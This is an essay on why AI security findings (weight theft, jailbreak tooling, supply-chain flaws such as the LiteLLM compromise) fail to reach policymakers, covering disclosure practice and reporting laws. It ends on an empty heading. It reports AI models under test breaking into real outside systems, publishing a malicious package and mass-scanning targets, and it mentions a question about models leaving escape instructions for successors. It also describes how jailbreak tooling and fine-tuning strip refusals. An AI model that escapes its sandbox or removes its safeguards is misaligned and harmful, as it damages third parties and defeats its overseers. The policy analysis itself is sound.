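# Why dull but serious AI security findings fail to reach policymakers

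## Three kinds of AI security finding and the people who pass them on

AI security is the part of computer security that protects AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Academics, company engineers, security firms and independent programmers work in the field, and they mostly produce findings, which are documented weaknesses or attacks that somebody could act on. Some findings have led to senators' letters, congressional hearings and bills, but many more circulate only among specialists. Dullness is a familiar explanation for why serious findings fail to reach policymakers (legislators, their staff and the officials who run agencies). Whether it is right depends on the kind of finding, who passes it on, and what counts as reaching a policymaker. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

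### Weights, jailbreak tooling and supply-chain flaws

The model behind a chatbot is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the computer runs a user's text through these weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, and it is expensive. In its study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copies the file therefore gets the trained model without paying to train it, and can run it for almost nothing. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do neither with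 a copy on someone else's machine.

Weights are easy to confuse with source code, the ordinary program text around a model. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but Fortune (2026) reported that no weights leaked. A rival could study the tool, but nobody could run Claude from the leaked code alone.

Meta's LLaMA model is the standard example of leaked weights. Meta released it to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the whole model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Senator Hawley's office (2023) published a letter in which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told Meta that they feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, was less concerned about the case when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier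 AI models*. He said Meta had been giving the model to nearly anyone who asked and meant to release it openly anyway. So the leak shows that weights can't be recalled once they are out, but it is weak evidence of how well a company could stop a determined thief if it tried.

Jailbreak tooling attacks a different protection, the training that makes models refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, and tooling is software that automates this, for instance by trying one rewording after another until one works. If the user has the model's weights, the software can remove the refusals altogether by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples, in this case examples of a model complying. Rescorla notes that fine-tuning is cheap compared with the original training. He judges guardrails "modestly effective" on models that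 a company hosts, but he does not expect them to restrain sophisticated users, who can turn to open models (those whose weights anyone may download).

According to the two senators' letter, ChatGPT declined to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son, in trouble and needing money, but LLaMA wrote it. A tool that removes refusals lets a fraudster get such a note even from a model trained to decline. Used on a more capable model, the same tool could unlock help with malware or weapons. Developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, even if they can fix their own hosted service.

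A supply-chain flaw is a weakness in something that other products are built on, such as a code package, a dataset or a downloaded model. LiteLLM, for example, is a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. Developers install it some 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM relied on, and stole a token, a kind of password for software. They used it to publish new versions of LiteLLM containing malware, which collected users' passwords and keys on installation and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's staff blocked these versions about two and a half hours after the upload, but users had already downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

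Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, passed on a count of 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version setting that would have blocked the bad release. Mercor, a $10 billion company that prepares training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told Nolan (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

### Dull is not the same as minor

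The word "dull" is more useful if it refers to four checkable properties of a finding, because it can otherwise sound like a complaint about readers.

First, there is no visible victim, because someone who copies a key or a file of weights leaves the original in place. The security company Trend Micro (2026) traced the discovery of the LiteLLM attack to a bug in the malware that made infected machines crash. Without that bug, LiteLLM's users might have noticed nothing.

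Harm is also uncertain, late, or both. Nevo's alarming example is a calculation about a hypothetical company. Suppose fifty employees can read the company's weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy. If the risks are independent, the chance that all fifty are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of at least one untrustworthy employee. The LiteLLM attack did happen, but its consequences took days to surface. The poisoned versions went up on 24 March 2026, and Mercor's confirmation came on 2 April. By 4 April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people and investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

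The vocabulary is another obstacle. PyPI's account of the cause opens with "an API token exposure from an exploited Trivy dependency". The phrase is accurate, but a reader needs three definitions to understand it.

Last, the remedy is mostly maintenance. PyPI advised programmers to specify the exact versions they install, wait a few days before taking a new release, replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and turn on two-factor login. These steps are easy to understand but have to be kept up indefinitely. In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributed the attack to a leaked key that nobody had revoked, and Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported malicious packages on PyPI and Docker, another distribution service.

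These properties lower a finding's salience, meaning how much attention the public, the press and politicians give it. Severity, by contrast, is how much harm the weakness could do, and to how many people. Security specialists score software flaws out of ten. Nevo says the score depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do and what the attacker needs beforehand, so a flaw that lets any stranger on the internet run any code they choose scores near ten. He adds that researchers find flaws that score this high fairly often, which is one reason a ten is not news in itself. The score also doesn't account for how many people use the program, so a flaw can score ten in a program nobody uses and endanger nobody.

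The two measures diverge in the cases already described. The LLaMA leak drew a letter from two senators, though in Nevo's judgement it was not a major event for security. The LiteLLM attack gave thieves credentials for thousands of companies, but much of the wider interest went to Mercor. An incident in July 2026 was high on both measures. OpenAI models under test, including one not yet released, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 10 August Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter urging the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with AI companies' chief executives. Representative Lieu's office announced a bipartisan "kill switch" bill, which would also impose duties as dull as PyPI's recommendations, requiring companies to report certain incidents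 and preserve forensic records.

Low salience, then, does not show whether a finding is minor or serious. Many findings go unread because they are unimportant, so anyone who says that policymakers ignore serious ones has to show separately that those findings are serious.

### Who carries a finding

Findings usually start with a researcher, who wants the flaw fixed and generally wants credit for finding it. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with discovering the LiteLLM attack. A researcher can warn the maker privately before publishing, as is the recommended custom in software, or publish at once, but cannot make anyone install the fix.

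The company concerned is usually the one that can fix the problem, and it often has most of the facts. Besides protecting its customers, it wants to protect its reputation, which affects how it describes what went wrong. Anthropic called its code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". After the LLaMA leak, Nellis, in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, quoted Meta as saying that its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Mercor confirmed its breach but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about a criminal gang's claim to have its data. Each statement may be true, but an outsider would have trouble judging severity from any of them.

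Journalists want stories their readers will follow, and they can bring a finding to people who never read security advisories. Trade press reporters write for the people who will have to install the fix, so Arghire's headline could name LiteLLM. Nolan was writing for *Fortune*'s business readers. Her headline mentions Mercor, its valuation and its famous customers, and her article first mentions LiteLLM in the fourth paragraph.

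Legislative staff are the least visible of the people who pass findings on to policymakers. A staffer works for one legislator or committee, covers many subjects at once, and looks for something the boss can do soon, which is often to send a letter. The letter to Meta asked nine questions and gave the company nine days to answer. On 30 April 2026, Senator Banks's office announced letters to the heads of nine technology companies, asking among other things whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models. Sending a letter takes almost no effort and puts a question on the public record, though the recipient may decline to answer.

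Committees have more power. They can summon witnesses, hear classified evidence, publish reports and decide whether a bill moves, but only on subjects within their jurisdiction. Members want their own committee to handle important subjects, so the way someone describes a problem matters a good deal. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The theft of model weights plainly belongs to an intelligence committee when described as espionage, but it does not obviously belong to any committee when described as poor password practice at a private firm.

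Agencies want to carry out the mandate they have with the staff they have. They can warn, write guidance and, where a statute allows it, punish. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to copy American models. The agencies needed no new law to issue the warning, but they do need staff. Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI, the government body that evaluates AI models, had no permanent director (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Citing press reports, he added that it no longer published its findings on content manipulation in Chinese models.

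### Six points on the route

"Failing to reach policymakers" covers at least six different failures, because a finding can stop at any of six points.

| Point | What has happened by then | What failing there means |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Someone has written the finding up where outsiders can read it | It stays inside a company, an agency or a private exchange |
| Covered in the press | Reporters have written about it | Only those who read technical advisories know |
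| Noticed by an official | A legislator, staffer or agency official has taken it up | The information is public and nobody in government is using it |
| Heard in committee | Witnesses or members have put it on a committee's record | Individual officials care, but the body with authority does not take it up |
| Written into law | The legislature has enacted a provision that covers it | Legislators know about the problem and have not legislated |
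| Enforced | An agency or court has applied the provision | A rule exists and nobody has to follow it |

This is only the usual order. An agency can act on a finding that no newspaper has covered, and a committee can hear unpublished findings in closed session. Dullness also explains some failures better than others. It is a plausible reason for an editor to pass over a poisoned code package, but a much weaker reason for a bill to stall when its sponsors already understand the problem. The likelier obstacles for the bill are too few votes, too little time on the calendar or a dispute over jurisdiction. The claim that dullness stops findings from getting through therefore needs to be tested separately at each step.

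Much confusion comes from mistaking one stage of policymaking for the next. On 22 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bill would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on distillation. Its sponsors had plainly noticed the problem, but introducing a bill is far from enacting one, and guidance binds nobody unless another rule makes it compulsory.

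Warnings that are heard don't always work either. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on Chinese open-weight models inside American products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, described how they had gathered evidence from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and from briefings by Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen opened by recalling that in 2012 the House Intelligence Committee had publicly warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked.

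Even after lawmakers pass a law, it may not cover a particular incident. California already had a law on advanced AI when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but according to KQED, the law didn't cover the incident.

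## Findings that companies and governments keep secret

Reporters and legislators can't consider a security finding until someone releases it from the organisation that made it or was harmed by what it describes. Most findings about AI companies' own security come from their staff, who see the break-ins and failed tests first. Intelligence agencies discover others. The companies and agencies can usually choose who else hears about a finding, and dullness has little to do with that choice because outsiders haven't seen the finding yet.

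### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times first reported the breach publicly in July 2024, relying on two anonymous sources who knew of it. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints that report.

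OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to another reprint, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to both sources, the executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security.

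The first reason fits American breach-notification laws, which protect people whose personal data leaks and don't require a company to announce the loss of its own technical secrets. The second reason depends on who the hacker was. The executives settled that question without the FBI, which investigates such breaches, so no official was in a position to notice if they were wrong. They may well have been right. The Times reported nothing that contradicted them, and Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the paper that even the theft of her own company's latest model would probably not do great harm.

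After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". The published accounts don't settle this dispute or link the memo to any particular change in security, although OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

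Employees had known about the intrusion for fifteen months before the public did. Aschenbrenner had alluded to it on a podcast, but without the details that the Times later reported. Fortune (2024) repeated the story the day after the Times published it, and newspapers from Malaysia to Hawaii reprinted it. Editors plainly thought readers would care, even though no customer had lost anything and no weights had gone missing. The intrusion had stayed out of the news because the company decided not to talk about it.

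### Why organisations keep quiet

The most obvious reason companies keep break-ins secret is to protect their reputations. A company that admits to a break-in looks less careful than a competitor that has said nothing about its own. The company that speaks is embarrassed immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other companies, which learn what to check.

Investors add to the pressure for secrecy, because bad news can lower a company's value just as it is raising money. But since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so the rule would not have applied to it even if it had come into force earlier. A listed company also decides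 for itself what is material, and the test concerns investors' money, so the theft of research notes might endanger other people without counting as material.

Companies also have legal reasons to say little about an incident, since anything they write may turn up in court. Mercor faced a class action within days of confirming its breach. House Democrats called for testimony about possible negligence in the hacking incidents of July 2026, according to KFBK News Radio's *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks* (2026). An executive who explains in a letter to Congress how staff misconfigured a test may be helping a future plaintiff. A company is also most likely to get a fact wrong early in an investigation, when outsiders most want answers.

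The best reason for secrecy is that publishing a weakness before it is fixed can help attackers. A laboratory may need months to fix a weakness in the way it stores model weights, because it may have to rebuild the storage. The case for secrecy ends once the weakness is fixed, which is why software researchers set deadlines for publication. It is also much stronger for the method of an attack than for the fact that one took place. OpenAI could have announced the 2023 intrusion, or told the FBI about it, without teaching anyone how to repeat it.

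Companies have employees and outsiders, such as testers and suppliers, sign confidentiality agreements. Some findings exist only because of these agreements, since a company would not open its records to a tester who was free to publish everything. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away equity that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after press reports about it.

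Governments can classify findings, which makes it a crime for officials to share them with anyone who lacks clearance. Committee members who hear a classified finding in closed session can't use it to persuade colleagues or voters. Agencies also keep some software flaws secret so they can use them for spying. The US National Security Agency did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and warned Microsoft only after thieves obtained the agency's attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the code in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it against hospitals and companies that had not installed the fix. The case supports arguments for both secrecy and disclosure, because publishing the code enabled the attack, but an earlier private warning to Microsoft would have given those hospitals years to update.

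### What the companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies were more forthcoming in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days later (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems during a hacking exercise.

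The cause was mundane. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its partner in the tests, had left the connection on. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Alspach described how one model reached a working database, another published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. Two of the three organisations did not know anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them.

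Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes a fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, but had missed the set that included this incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

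Anthropic's staff did not know about the January incident, so the company was not hiding it. The evidence sat in its files for about seven months before anyone read it. A rule requiring companies to report what they discover would not have brought it out any sooner. Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, which is some evidence that one company's disclosure helps others, though it may have worked so quickly only because the Hugging Face break-in was front-page news.

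On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, seeking more than the companies' own accounts. The two letters had 51 signatures (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI received 23 questions and had two weeks to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. The Democrats also asked for the logs, the step-by-step records of the models' actions. Because the majority party controls the House's committees, the Democrats could not compel anyone to testify and had to ask the Speaker for hearings.

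Both companies replied, and Casar published their replies along with his objections. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2 September 2026), he called each response "insufficient". Neither company had released its logs. He told OpenAI that he was worried about the limited scope of its investigation, and told Anthropic that it had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to hold it. It also had not said whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public about such events, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to reply again.

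Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient", judging it against everything he had asked for. It still contained enough for him to list "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" among the company's errors. Sandboxing means isolating a program from everything around it. His complaint about the unanswered questions is stronger than his complaint about the logs. Raw logs of a break-in contain the working steps of the attack and perhaps the victim's data, so there are decent grounds for not giving them to 51 offices. A count of escapes would be of almost no use to an attacker. Anthropic's September search went some way towards a count, but it mainly covered tests and training, while Casar had asked about models that the company's own staff were using.

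### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had been gathering the transcripts for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In September 2026, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident, according to METR's *Updates*. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is the best-documented case of a company deciding how much of an evaluator's evidence outsiders may see, though it does not concern a security weakness.

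METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

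Much less was withheld from earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

Readers of the public documents could miss important information. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Brinsa compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. According to the public version, research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two versions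 are consistent, but only the private one shows how close the estimate was to two. This mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

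Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text on the committee's behalf. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), on the grounds that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In a reply the same day, under the same title, Byrne (2026) wrote that he saw the case for not publishing the material, but not why that ruled out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

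Byrne's distinction also matters for security findings. Most arguments for secrecy are arguments against publication. They are much weaker against telling a few people who have a duty of confidentiality, though they still have some force. Nevo's arithmetic for fifty employees implies that each extra reader slightly raises the chance of a leak. Evaluators are targets too. In August, METR reported two security incidents from earlier in the year, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed that the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is also harder to judge than a worry about hackers. The redactions protect the company's lead, and they also protect the public if faster rivals would make AI more dangerous. Nobody without the redacted text can tell how much the redactions serve the public and how much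 they serve the company.

### Rules that force reports out

If companies decide for themselves which findings to disclose, legislators will hear mostly what companies are willing to tell them. Two laws limit that choice, and a US Senate bill would limit it further. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would cover companies that supply advanced models to the Defense Department.

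| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who else sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | The office may pass reports to legislators; the public gets an anonymised annual summary | In force since January 2026; first summary due from January 2027 |
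| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or infrastructure | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 for cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nobody automatically | Reporting duty since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| S. 4656 | Weight theft, attempts at it and weaknesses that could allow it; foreign spying; supply-chain compromises; alarming model behaviour | 72 hours, or 7 days for newly found weaknesses and model behaviour | The Defense Department | The Armed Services committees, within 7 days | Introduced on 2 June 2026 and referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |

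SB 53 has the narrowest definitions. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in California, and the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone died or was injured, or the harm was catastrophic. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These definitions help explain why, as KQED reported, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law. The office that receives the reports must also weigh trade secrets and security before passing any to legislators, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

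The EU's list fits the events of 2026 better, since it includes cyberattacks in which a model played a part. But the AI Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased when it broke into Hugging Face, so a company could dispute whether it had to report at all. Neither the Act nor the code obliges the Commission to pass incident reports to the European Parliament. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had to ask the minister for AI which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, letter of 4 September 2026).

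Gillibrand's bill, as introduced, comes closest to covering dull but serious findings. It is the only one of the three that names supply-chain compromises, and the only one with a fixed deadline for telling legislators. However, it would bind only the Defense Department's suppliers. Reports would be kept from the public under procedures to protect trade secrets and details of unfixed weaknesses, which seems a reasonable answer to the fear of helping attackers. An intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would most clearly count if a foreign adversary was behind it. Reporting would therefore still depend partly on a judgement about who was responsible, which OpenAI's executives made without the FBI.

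Whistleblower rules are meant for cases in which a company knows of a problem and doesn't disclose it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior at work. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the report. An employee with Aschenbrenner's job might qualify, but a warning that the company's secrets were easy to steal would be protected only if the employee could tie it to a catastrophic risk. The law would not protect a conversation with a newspaper.

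The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would fit such a warning much better. It defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means, and would protect employees who report one to federal agencies or members of Congress. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when they have already reported through official channels and the authorities have not acted in time.

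## How security flaws are reported, and why AI flaws fit badly

Whistleblower laws are for people inside a company, but outsiders who find a flaw also need to tell somebody who can do something about it. Makers of ordinary software have had a system for handling such reports since the 1990s, though it has never included legislators. It works reasonably well for flaws in code, including the code around AI models, but much less well for flaws in the models themselves.

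### From the Morris worm to the ninety-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It got in through flaws in common Unix programs and by guessing weak passwords. A design mistake made it infect the same machines over and over until they slowed to a crawl. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the network, though there was no reliable count. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere soon had fixes but no agreed way of distributing them. Many sites had disconnected to stop the worm, which also cut them off from the emails explaining how to remove it.

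Later that month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University as a permanent contact point. Anyone could report a flaw to it. CERT's staff told the software's maker privately and published an advisory once there was a fix. At first there was no deadline, so a maker could keep a flaw hidden for a long time by doing nothing. Administrators complained that the people breaking into their machines knew about flaws that they themselves did not.

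Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993, gave users the information directly. Subscribers posted flaws in full, often with working attack code and sometimes before a fix existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that users could at least switch off the affected program and that public embarrassment made companies fix flaws faster. Opponents replied that attackers read Bugtraq and most users didn't. In 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre wrote an essay attacking full disclosure as "information anarchy". The worms didn't clearly support either side. Published details may well have helped the attackers, but fixes had been available to the victims for weeks or months.

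Deadlines more or less ended the quarrel. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after an agreed period, whether or not the maker has fixed it. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days in 2014, which has since become the usual limit. Finders have power only because they are free to publish at the deadline, so companies have sometimes used legal threats to stop them. *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention*, part of a guide from CERT/CC, the team that grew out of the original CERT, advises companies that such threats usually draw more attention to the flaw and make other finders less willing to report. A finder dealing with a company that has a record of legal threats can publish anonymously or ask a coordinator to act as a neutral third party.

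### One flaw, step by step

Log4j is a free component that a great many programs use to keep logs. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j, to report a flaw. An attacker who got Log4j to record a certain kind of text could make it fetch and run a program the attacker had chosen. On many websites, an attacker could do this by typing the text into a form.

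Apache first reserved a number for the flaw, CVE-2021-44228. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run since 1999. The government funds the list, and that money nearly ran out in April 2025. Before the list, security companies each had their own names for flaws, and an administrator who received two warnings could not easily tell whether they described the same flaw. A CVE record contains the number, the product and versions affected, a short description and some links. MITRE lets several hundred other organisations, many of them software makers, assign numbers too.

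Apache's volunteers then worked on a fix. The secrecy lasted about two weeks, until attack code appeared in public on 9 December. Apache released a corrected version within about a day. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, later found traces of attacks from 1 December.

The next step was a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, four of the questions are about how easy the attack is: whether it works over the internet, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to click on something. Three more are about how far the attacker can read the system's data, alter it, or put the system out of action. The easiest possible attack adds about 3.9 points and the worst possible damage adds about 5.9, for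 a total of 9.8 after rounding. That is why Nevo could tell his interviewers that a flaw letting any stranger run any code scores near ten. The Log4j flaw scored the maximum of 10.0 because it also let attackers get from the vulnerable program into other systems, which the formula gives extra weight.

NIST republished the record with its score in the National Vulnerability Database. Scanning programs that compare companies' software with such databases began to flag Log4j. Administrators installed the new version. Before the end of December they had three more to install, because people examining the fix kept finding problems.

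### Advice for the person who installs the fix

Each product of this process helps an administrator decide what to do. The CVE number identifies the flaw, the score suggests how urgent it is, and the advisory names the version to install. Nobody in the process has the job of writing a page for legislators on how many people are at risk, or on whether the maker keeps repeating the same mistake. The US government does read this information closely, but mainly to protect its own computers. After the Log4j flaw became public, CISA ordered federal agencies to find and repair their affected systems.

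Officials can therefore hear about serious flaws late. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most of the world's processors. Intel told companies that would have to help with the repairs, but it did not tell US government cybersecurity officials until the flaws became public in January 2018. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the flaws that July. Intel's decision was consistent with coordinated disclosure, since officials had no patch to write and every extra person who knew increased the risk of a leak.

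Since September 2021, China has instead required makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the Log4j flaw. Western specialists fear that the rule supplies Chinese state hackers with unfixed flaws, which is a fair reason not to copy it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has narrower reporting duties, due to start in September 2026. Makers must report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

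Some weaknesses need a law because no patch will fix them. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Most owners didn't know, and there was no practical way to update many of the devices. A British ban on shared default passwords in consumer devices took effect in 2024. A CVE record has no field for marking a weakness that needs a law. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, did write for policymakers. Its 2022 review of Log4j warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

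The people who write the patches are falling behind. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in free software and publishes a running count. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629, about one in eight, had been fixed. Some of the reports were recent and some fixes may have gone unannounced, but the gap is large. AI has made flaws easier to find, while volunteers still have to check each report and change the code.

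### What doesn't fit when the flaw is in a model

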